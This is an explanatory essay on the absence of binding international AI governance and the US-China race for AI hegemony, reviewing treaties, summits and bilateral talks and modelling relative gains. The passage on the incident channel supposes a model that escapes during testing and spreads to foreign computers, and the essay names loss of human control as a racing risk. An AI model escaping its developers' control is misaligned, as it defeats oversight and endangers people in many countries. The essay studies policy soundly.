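# The lack of effective global AI governance and the risk of a zero-sum race for AI hegemony

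## The claim and the terms it uses

Global AI governance consists of the rules, institutions and agreements through which states try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. So far it is weak. No international body can make the leading AI countries and companies accept limits, check what they are building, or penalize those that break the limits. Many people who study the subject think this gap drives the leaders, above all the United States and China, into a race for dominance in which safety suffers and each sees a rival's gain as its own loss.

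*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) presents a recent version of this worry. It discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than that. Some people believe that the first country to develop such AI could dominate the world. The paper argues that a country acting on this belief runs the risks that a rival may overtake it, that the contest may end in war, and that humans may lose control of the technology. Critics differ over which step of the argument they reject.

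### Who builds frontier AI, and what they build it with

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Only a few companies build them. In mid-November 2026, models from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, held the top three places in the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Meta and xAI, which SpaceX now owns, have comparable resources but rank lower.

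The closest competitors are Chinese, though the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of its index in October, the leading model scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46. Kimi was the best of the open-weight models, those whose developers let anyone download the trained system, although Moonshot had not yet released the files. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in time instead, and on December 3 it put the same model 93 days behind the best proprietary systems. The research group Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. The 93-day gap is shorter than any in Epoch's range, but the two figures do not establish that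 China is catching up, because Epoch's comparison covers models only up to December 2025 and uses a different measure.

Besides talent, these companies most need compute, meaning both the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI and the amount of calculation they supply. Deep learning, the dominant method, performs steadily better with more data and more calculation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) treats the growth of compute as the key physical trend behind progress at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million two years later.

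AI compute is also concentrated in a few companies and countries. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Customs records and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

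This is partly because the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told TIME that limited access to such chips "has been the primary constraint on China's AI progress". But Epoch AI estimates that chips smuggled into China through 2025 make up roughly a third of the country's total compute, with a wide margin of error.

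### A race between companies inside a race between states

The companies compete for customers, money and compute, but they also do business with one another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of one xAI data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI.

Governments are running a second race alongside this commercial one. President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins" and has warned that regulating the technology would help China, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) shortly before a planned meeting between Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. The companies also take part in this second race, but not wholeheartedly. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their products in China and argue that the United States must protect its lead, but they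 also want to cooperate with China on safety. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. He wanted Washington to slow China's progress and keep the chip restrictions, but wrote in the same essay that global pacing would require China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

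Companies race one another within a larger race between states. A government can end a race between companies on its own territory by passing a law that binds them all. Nobody has that power over states, which is why Rendall and colleagues regard a race to the bottom as much harder to control beyond the borders of a sovereign state. Fear of a foreign rival also gives a government a reason to leave its own companies alone, so companies that dislike regulation have a reason to keep that fear alive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes policymakers and industry leaders, especially in the United States but also in China, using the language of an arms race to resist rules at home and constraints from abroad.

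### Binding rules and effective governance

A binding rule is a legal obligation, while a voluntary rule is a pledge, declaration or set of principles that a state or company may drop without legal consequence. For example, the European Union's AI Act is binding on those it covers, but the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are voluntary. Voluntary rules can still change behaviour through reputation or habit, but they offer little assurance to a state or company worried about what its rivals will do.

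Nor does binding force suffice. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a binding treaty, and the United States, Russia and China all belong to it. It has no inspectors, however, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. For frontier AI, then, "effective" governance has to mean something fairly demanding, and four tests capture it:

- The rules bind in law.
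- They include the leading powers, which at present means at least the United States and China.
- They cover the development of frontier AI, and not only particular uses of it.
- Somebody checks compliance, and a breach carries a cost.

The tests are strict because, in this argument, governance has to give each competitor enough assurance about the others to risk slowing down. One could use looser tests, since an arrangement that fails one of these may still do some good, for instance by giving officials a telephone line for emergencies.

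### Zero-sum, positive-sum and negative-sum contests

A contest is zero-sum when whatever one side gains the other loses. Suppose countries A and B sell AI services to a hundred foreign customers and start with fifty each. If ten customers switch from B to A, A gains ten and B loses ten, so the changes add up to zero.

In a positive-sum contest, the two sides together end up better off. If A and B share a technique for finding dangerous faults in AI systems, and it saves A $6 billion and B $2 billion, both gain and the total is $8 billion. B may still refuse to share if it cares mostly about relative gains, meaning how it fares compared with its rival.

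A negative-sum contest leaves the two countries worse off in total. Suppose A and B each spend $10 billion on a hurried effort to win the other's customers, and neither succeeds. Each loses $10 billion, for a combined loss of $20 billion. If A's effort instead takes $15 billion of business from B, A ends up $5 billion ahead and B $25 billion behind, so the combined loss is still $20 billion. The business that changed hands was a zero-sum prize, but the contest was negative-sum because of what both countries spent on it.

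The case for global rules assumes that the "zero-sum race" between the United States and China is only partly zero-sum. On this view, the two countries see the prize as zero-sum, but the race for it is negative-sum because of its costs and shared dangers, so both can gain from restraint. If the contest were zero-sum in every respect, any treaty that helped one country would hurt the other by the same amount, and they would have nothing to negotiate about.

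Some critics think even the prize is described wrongly. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott objects that AI has no finish line comparable to a moon landing, and cites the internet and the satellite navigation system GPS as technologies whose benefits spread widely. Scott also uses GPS as an example of global collaboration, but it is a better example of shared gains, because the American military built it.

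### A technology race or an arms race

Politicians and journalists often speak of an AI arms race, but scholars mostly avoid the term for the competition as a whole. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds broad agreement that the term doesn't fit because AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the economy and society, rather than a single weapon. Many of these scholars prefer "technology race", but accept that such a race can include an arms race in military AI.

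Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, makes a fuller case against the term "arms race". As *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) summarises it, he argues that AI is too diffuse to count the way missiles are counted, that military spending on it has grown far more slowly than spending does in a true arms race, and that the pattern looks like an ordinary security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. His point about spending holds only for military budgets. Epoch AI estimated that total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and the companies leading the construction were raising theirs by about 70% a year. Spending on that scale is abnormal, but most of it is commercial, which supports the choice of "technology race".

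The label matters in practice because a state that gives up a more capable AI system, unlike one that gives up a missile, also loses what the system would have done for its medicine, industry and science. Restraint therefore requires a greater sacrifice, and the temptation to cheat is stronger. AI systems are also harder for inspectors to count than missiles.

Calling this competition a "race" also implies that each side speeds up because it fears the other will get there first. Two countries that both invest heavily for their own reasons are not racing in this sense. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* makes the same distinction between reciprocal competition and "parallel modernization". Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence yet, at least judging by its public words and conduct. They add that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting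 that a race is under way.

### The five premises

With these terms in place, the argument comes down to five premises.

1. **No effective global governance of frontier AI exists.** A single agreement in force that passed all four tests would refute this.

2. **The leaders believe, rightly or not, that whoever leads in AI gains lasting power at others' expense.** The usual name for such power is AI hegemony, a lead large and lasting enough for one state to set terms for the others. The premise is false if the people who make the decisions in Washington, Beijing and the leading companies expect any lead to be brief or harmless, and plan accordingly.

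3. **Given the first two premises, each leader has reason to race even if all of them would prefer joint restraint.** Game theorists know one form of this predicament as the prisoner's dilemma. The premise fails if a leader would do better to slow down even while its rival sped ahead, or if the rivals could keep to joint restraint with nobody to enforce it.

4. **Racing lowers safety and raises dangers that all share.** Evidence that developers took no less care as competition tightened would count against this, as would evidence that the harm from carelessness falls only on the careless.

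5. **Institutions that would change these incentives can be designed and agreed.** This is wrong if no scheme could detect cheating in time to matter, or if one of the leading powers would refuse every scheme that could.

The second premise concerns what the leaders believe, so it can be true even if AI hegemony is unattainable. The fifth is independent of the other four, so someone could accept those four and still reject it. That person would agree that the race is dangerous but see no way to negotiate an end to it. Their remaining options would be to try to win the race or to deter rivals from pressing ahead.

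## What international rules for AI exist and what they lack

By early December 2026, governments had written one treaty on AI, set up two UN bodies, issued several codes and declarations, and agreed on an emergency channel between Washington and Beijing. None of these passes all four tests of effective governance, and most fail at least three, so the first premise holds.

| Instrument | Binds in law | Includes the US and China | Covers the development of frontier AI | Checks, and a cost for breaches |
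|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention, a 2024 treaty on AI and human rights | Not yet in force | US signed but has not ratified; China absent | Mostly not | Parties report on themselves; no penalties |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No | Open to both | Only as a subject of study and debate | None |
| G7 Hiroshima Process, a code of conduct for AI developers | No | US only | Yes | Voluntary company reports; no penalties |
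| AI summits, from Bletchley (2023) to New Delhi (2026) | No | Both at Bletchley; US refused the Paris text | In part, through company pledges | None |
| Network of AI safety institutes | No | US only | In part, through work on testing | Voluntary access to models; no penalties |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese proposal | No | China only | No limits proposed | None |
| Paris Call, a pledge of November 2026 | No | Neither | In part | Outside testing "where appropriate"; no penalties |
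| US-China dialogue and incident channel | No | Both | No | None |

### The only treaty is not yet in force

The treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The treaty, which opened for signature on September 5, 2024, requires each party to take measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024).

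Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. A signature only signals an intention to join, and a state is bound once it ratifies. Only the European Union had ratified, on May 15, 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from countries that are. The convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so as of that October count it could not do so before February 2027.

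China has not signed the treaty and currently can't, because only Council of Europe members, the EU and the outside countries that helped draft it may sign. Other countries can join only by invitation after the treaty takes effect, and every existing party must consent to the invitation.

The treaty's exemptions are the bigger problem for the present argument. Suppose the treaty were in force, the United States had ratified it, and an American company were training a model far more capable than any before it. The treaty would probably not apply to the company until it released the model, because research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" is exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A lawyer might argue that testing a sufficiently dangerous model always has that potential, but the text sets no threshold and gives no outside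 body the power to rule on the point. If the project served national security, the government could decline to apply the treaty to it, provided that the work respected international law. The treaty would not cover a national defence project at all.

Governments can also choose whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU declared that it would rely on its own AI Act. Ratification has therefore added little to the obligations of companies selling AI in the EU.

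No one would inspect the parties' compliance either. Each party reports on its own conduct to a conference of all the parties, within two years of joining and periodically after that, and appoints its own domestic overseer. The parties settle disputes by negotiation, and any of them can leave on roughly three months' notice. This may be reasonable for a human rights treaty. The treaty is meant to protect people from harmful uses of AI, and the risk management it calls for, including testing before first use where appropriate, would help with that. But the United States and China would learn very little from it about what each other's laboratories were building.

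### Forums, codes and pledges

The United Nations has the widest membership of any forum. Its General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI. The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, according to the United Nations (2026). The panel presented a preliminary report at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended.

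The Dialogue produced a summary by its two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, but no obligations. According to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a digest from the UN's technology office (ODET), the co-chairs "observed four areas of emerging convergence": AI holds promise but has wide-ranging implications; poorer countries lack the computing power and skills to benefit from it; human rights, and especially children, need protection; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Three of the four themes in the meeting's programme have clear counterparts among these areas, but the fourth, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", does not. This is weak evidence about what 163 delegations think, since two diplomats chose the headings, but it suggests that a universal forum can agree more easily on access to AI than on limits to it.

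The scientific panel may matter more than the Dialogue. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, argues that countries cannot reach agreements without a shared basic assessment of the risks. With members from many countries, the panel could provide one, but it cannot make anyone act on it.

Smaller groups have addressed frontier AI in more detail. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, wrote a code of conduct through its Hiroshima Process for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. Under the code, developers should look for risks before and after release, protect their models from theft and publish what their systems can and cannot do. The OECD later created a questionnaire for companies to report how they follow the code. The code comes close to covering the subject matter required by the third test, but companies take part voluntarily and China is not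 in the G7.

The first AI summit was held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish plans for handling severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This is the closest the summits have come to limiting frontier AI, but the companies set the thresholds themselves and can change their plans without breaking any law.

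The summits then shifted towards investment and access. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, and the New Delhi summit in February 2026 ended with another voluntary text.

The Bletchley summit also led to AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their dangers. In November 2024, the United States and nine other members launched an international network of these institutes that did not include China. The institutes compare testing methods and have run joint tests, which any future inspection system would need. But they mostly depend on companies' goodwill. Chatham House notes that regulators rely on developers' own reports or voluntary access, and can rarely demand the results of safety tests.

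In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered Shanghai as its base. The proposal covers coordination and technology sharing but sets no limits on what anyone may build. A year later, at its annual AI conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them developing, according to Asia Times (2026). These partnerships give China support on AI policy, but they do not include the United States, the country whose restraint China would most want.

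The newest of these pledges is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on November 9, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The governments of the United States and China did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Having leading American developers on record in favour of outside testing is useful, but the phrase "where appropriate" lets a company decide that testing is not appropriate.

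### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for the second test, have dealt with each other mainly outside these forums. Fudan University traces their official talks on AI to November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in San Francisco. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

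No further official dialogue on AI took place until well into Trump's second term. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and a few days later Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry had confirmed the two leaders' agreement to start a dialogue on AI. AI was not a main subject of the visit. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* says that technology issues were only lightly discussed and that neither side's official account mentioned the growing competition over technology. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the first AI talks under the Trump administration would take place before Xi's visit to Washington.

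Xi's visit from September 23 to 25 produced the most concrete result so far. Each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two texts agree on nearly everything. The two countries will hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round due in November, and will set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

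The American text calls the technology "Super Intelligence (SI)", while the Chinese text calls it AI. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has tried to replace it, so in White House documents "super intelligence" now means AI, not the far more powerful systems that researchers mean by the word. The White House said that both sides had agreed to the new name, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but neither the Chinese text nor Xinhua's report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses it. The difference is harmless as long as everyone understands it, but a treaty on superintelligence would need a more careful definition.

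More importantly, neither passage defines an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese company lost control of a model during testing and the model spread to computers abroad, Beijing might regard this as an incident, as the company's private misfortune or as a state secret. The agreement doesn't oblige it to treat the event as an incident, so for now the channel depends on each government wanting to talk.

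*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details and reported no major breakthroughs. It also reported a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw such measures as an attempt to make stability between the two countries more durable. That seems a fair reading, since a working channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would be useful even if both countries kept building AI as fast as they could.

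Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, at a summit of Pacific economies. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control. Trump also said that he and Xi agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but he did not say which.

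The day after, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters account of his interview, in which he described the understanding in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone picking a target, while the second might cover only the order that starts a campaign. Voice of America reported that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, which would leave no text to show which version is right. An unwritten understanding can still guide two leaders who mean to keep it, but their successors and generals have much less to go on.

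In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The two governments went from no official dialogue on AI to a planned series of talks in about half a year, which is quick for diplomacy. But their agreements cover only exchanging views, military use and handling emergencies, and do not limit the development of frontier AI.

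### Why the gap persists

Chatham House attributes the deadlock to objections from both the United States and China. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it sees no reason to constrain them through an international agreement. At present it prefers not to regulate them much. China cannot accept outsiders gaining access to the confidential weights of its models (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or to its companies' training process.

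The American half of this explanation is incomplete. US law can slow American companies but not Chinese ones, so if Washington worried enough about Chinese AI, it would have a reason to accept limits on its own companies in exchange for limits on China's. It has so far preferred to restrict China's access to chips, which places little burden on American AI developers and requires nobody's consent. The administration also objects to international control on principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

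China sounds much more willing. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to international oversight of AI within a UN framework. But the existing UN framework has no inspectors, so supporting it commits China to very little. China's willingness would become clear only if someone offered it an agreement with real inspection, which nobody has done. The American position has therefore given China a fairly easy way to look responsible. China might accept more than Chatham House expects, particularly if inspectors could check compliance without seeing the model weights.

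The United States resists a binding rule, and China resists the checks that would make such a rule worth having. China might accept a treaty without inspection, but the United States would then have to rely on China's word. Adding inspection would address that concern, but if Chatham House is right, China would not join.

The two countries also favour different forums. According to Chatham House, the United States is withdrawing from international organisations and building a coalition called "Pax Silica" around secure supply chains, while China is strengthening a parallel set of institutions. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that agreement is easier among like-minded countries than in wider groups, which have less common ground. The G7 could write a detailed code partly because China is not a member. Both countries belong to the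 UN, but it usually works by consensus, which in Chatham House's view pushes negotiations towards the lowest common denominator. As a result, the forums that include both powers tend to say the least about frontier AI.

Other governments have not made up for this. Many developing countries want computing power and training data more than they want restrictions, and middle powers worry about losing access to the best systems. These priorities are sensible for most of them. A country with no frontier company would lose nothing directly from a limit on frontier development, but it may fear offending the suppliers it depends on.

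Even a government that wants to check an AI company might struggle to do so. When Britain set up its AI safety institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years. Chatham House says the major private laboratories spend more than that in a week. Many regulators also lack the staff, computers and legal powers to examine a company's models. Chatham House concludes that a durable system may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become plainly worse than cooperating.

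Two proposals from November 2026 are meant to bring about international AI rules sooner. On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

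The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could pass the second test if they both signed. The earlier texts lack the "independent checks" and "independent oversight" in these proposals. But China has most reason to resist those parts, and the American objection to global regulation applies to both plans in full. The most likely outcome is probably a declaration that keeps those phrases but adds a qualifier like the one in the Paris Call. The proposals would look different if a serious accident happened before the negotiators met.

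### The case for distributed governance

Some scholars think the search for one global framework is a mistake. They believe many overlapping forums, technical standards and national laws already govern AI to a large extent, and that the lack of a central authority is an advantage.

Kerry and colleagues compare this arrangement to the internet, which nobody governs centrally. Separate organisations, with little government involvement, set the protocols that let traffic pass between networks, and if one route fails, the traffic takes another. Kerry and colleagues argue that AI changes too quickly, and raises too many different problems, for a single agency to handle. With many bodies, some efforts will duplicate others and some will fail, but governments can see which ones succeed, and a blocked negotiation in one forum need not stop the others.

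Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, offers evidence that existing international approaches to AI governance are already compatible. His project at Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It found that the bodies had settled on similar priorities without negotiating them with one another, such as accountability for automated decisions, data protection and help for workers. Turobov had expected them to split along geopolitical lines.

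To keep AI decisions open to challenge, the Pacific economic forum APEC relies on human officials to authorise them, while ASEAN wants people to be told when an AI system affects a decision about them. Turobov calls such rules functionally equivalent, meaning they protect people in different ways but to much the same effect. He thinks this kind of agreement will last longer than a negotiated treaty because it comes from problems that countries share and does not depend on their leaders getting along.

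This is an achievement if the documents reflect what governments do, but counting documents cannot show whether they do. The priorities also mainly concern how people use AI. A country gains from protecting its citizens' data or warning them about automated decisions even if its rivals do neither, but a country that limits frontier development alone may fall behind. The comparison with the internet has the same weakness, because a network that ignores the shared protocols cuts itself off from everyone else, whereas a company or state that ignores a limit on AI might pull ahead.

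The European Union's AI Act is the strongest single piece of distributed governance. It is legally binding and applies to American and Chinese companies that put their models on the European market. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Within Europe, the act passes the first test and, on paper, the fourth.

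The EU's act passes the third test only in part. Its duties apply to models offered on the European market, so a developer could train a powerful system and keep it for its own use, or sell it only elsewhere. The act also exempts AI meant solely for military or national security purposes. It fails the second test because it binds companies that do business in Europe, not the American or Chinese governments. Few other countries have copied the act, though the EU had hoped they would. Chatham House finds that countries that might have followed it have turned away from strict rules or towards deals with the two leading powers. It adds that the EU set aside only €1 billion to implement and enforce the act, and that the code of practice, which guides developers on how to comply, is non-binding and open to political pressure.

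One instrument needs to meet all four tests, but distributed governance addresses them only through separate instruments. The AI Act is binding and has penalties, the UN includes both leading powers, and the G7 code covers frontier development. An official in Washington deciding whether it is safe to slow down needs to know that China has accepted the same limit and that somebody would notice if it cheated. The official cannot learn what a laboratory in Beijing is training from a European fine on a company selling chatbots in Paris.

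Some advocates of the distributed approach accept a version of this point. Kerry and colleagues write that no broader consensus on limiting military AI is possible until the United States and China agree. The same seems true of frontier AI in general. Overlapping forums may be the better way to deal with privacy, discrimination or product safety, and a treaty between the two powers would not replace them, but this does not refute the first premise.

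## What AI hegemony means and when the contest for it is zero-sum

Weak governance would do less harm if nobody expected to gain much by getting ahead in AI. The second premise is that the leaders expect a lasting gain at others' expense. People who talk about "winning" in AI may mean hegemony, something weaker, or something much stronger.

### Kinds of advantage

The weakest form of AI hegemony is market leadership, which American companies have now. It brings in money and influence, but customers can leave. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. A company therefore can't expect to hold a market for long without improving its model.

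A monopoly over part of the supply chain lets its holder refuse to supply others. ASML, a Dutch company, makes almost all the machines that print circuits on chips. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper the Austrian institute oiip produced in cooperation with the Ministry of Defence, reports that China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, minerals that chipmakers need. But neither monopoly lets its holder dictate to everyone else. ASML's machines contain American components, and Washington used that dependence to press the Netherlands into refusing export licences for China. China answered American chip restrictions by banning exports of critical minerals, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

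A hegemon would have to withstand refusals of this kind. The United States seems closer to being able to do so than China, since Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research that found China more exposed to disruption of the chip supply chain. But the United States still relies on Taiwan for chips and largely on China for refined minerals.

The strongest kind of AI hegemony is what Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Other states can still defy a weaker hegemon if they accept the consequences. After 1945, the United States shaped the rules of world trade and finance but could not rule the Soviet Union, which a state with a decisive strategic advantage could have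 done.

Only one state at a time can be the hegemon, so competition for that position is zero-sum. But AI also produces medicines, wealth and scientific results that many countries can enjoy at once. The more governments care about being the hegemon, the more zero-sum the whole contest is.

### What the leaders say about winning

The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan and wrote that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In *Collaboration, not competition, should shape AI governance*, Scott (2025) reads this as a zero-sum view of AI. The wording is a little softer than that, because allies can share in the victory, but it clearly implies that someone else will lose.

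In 2024 a congressional advisory commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that losing the lead to China would be a "national security threat". Company leaders have encouraged this view. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's March 2025 warning to the government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

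Chinese officials use the word "hegemony" mainly as a charge against the United States. The foreign ministry's paper *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023) accused Washington of using its technological monopoly to hold other countries back. In September 2026, the ministry complained of vicious competition in AI, which it said "serves no one's interest". *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes both the complaint and Xin Qiang, a scholar at Fudan University. Xin warned against using AI governance to lock in existing technological advantages. If officials in Beijing share that worry, they may see a treaty that froze capabilities at today's levels as another form of American hegemony.

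A government that wanted to dominate others would probably deny it, so these statements are weak evidence of what China intends. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no sign of a race to AGI in either China's public rhetoric or the available evidence on its investment. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay supposes that officials in Beijing know the American idea of a decisive advantage but have not thought through what it implies. The second premise is therefore well supported for Washington and the leading American companies, but much less so for Beijing.

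### Relative gains

Political scientists debated in the 1980s and 1990s whether rivals can cooperate when they care about rank. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) argued that cooperation is hard because no authority stands above states to protect them, so each must worry that a partner who gains more will be a stronger enemy later. A state may therefore turn down a deal that would make it better off.

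In a simple version of his idea, each state values a deal at its own gain minus *k* times its rival's gain, where *k* measures how much the state minds the rival's gain. If *k* is 0, the state considers only its own gain. If *k* is 1, it minds a gain for the rival as much as it values an equal gain of its own.

Suppose a deal is worth 10 to A and 6 to B:

- A values it at 10 − 6*k*.
- B values it at 6 − 10*k*.

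B refuses the deal once *k* exceeds 0.6, even though it would gain 6, while A accepts until *k* reaches about 1.67. If A gives 2 of its gain to B, each gets 8 and values the deal at 8 − 8*k*, which is positive for every *k* below 1. So when *k* is between 0.6 and 1, A and B can still agree if they divide the gains more evenly.

At *k* = 1 this no longer works. A values any deal at its own gain minus B's, and B values it at the opposite, so the two valuations always add up to zero and no deal can please both. Calling the AI contest zero-sum in every respect means claiming that *k* is 1 for everything at stake.

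It is hard to believe that *k* is 1 for any government. Suppose an agreement would prevent an AI accident that would do 8 units of damage to each country. At *k* = 1, each government subtracts its rival's full gain from its own, so the agreement is worth 8 − 8 = 0 to both. Such a government would not care about a disaster at home as long as its rival suffered equally. It seems more likely that *k* varies with the subject, and is high for weapons and low for shared dangers.

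Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) suggests why states' concern about a rival's gains would vary. The states in its model care only about their own welfare, but they worry about a rival's gain when the rival could use it to attack them. They stop cooperating if they would lose so little by fighting that attack is a real threat, and the same states cooperate if they would lose enough.

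Nuclear weapons make a war between the United States and China enormously destructive, so on Powell's account *k* should be fairly low. The exception would be AI that weakened nuclear deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI-based intelligence work could reveal where a country keeps its missiles and submarines, giving an attacker hope of destroying them before they could be used. Even a false impression that a rival could do this might alarm a government.

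Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that states also worry less about relative gains when there are more of them. If there are three other states of similar strength, and each state compares itself with the average of the other four, B is more willing to accept the uneven deal. A gains 10 and the three outsiders gain nothing, so the average gain of B's rivals is 2.5. B now values the deal at 6 − 2.5*k* and accepts it for any *k* below 2.4, up from 0.6 with only two states. B also has a new reason to accept, because A could offer the deal to another state instead.

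### One contest or two

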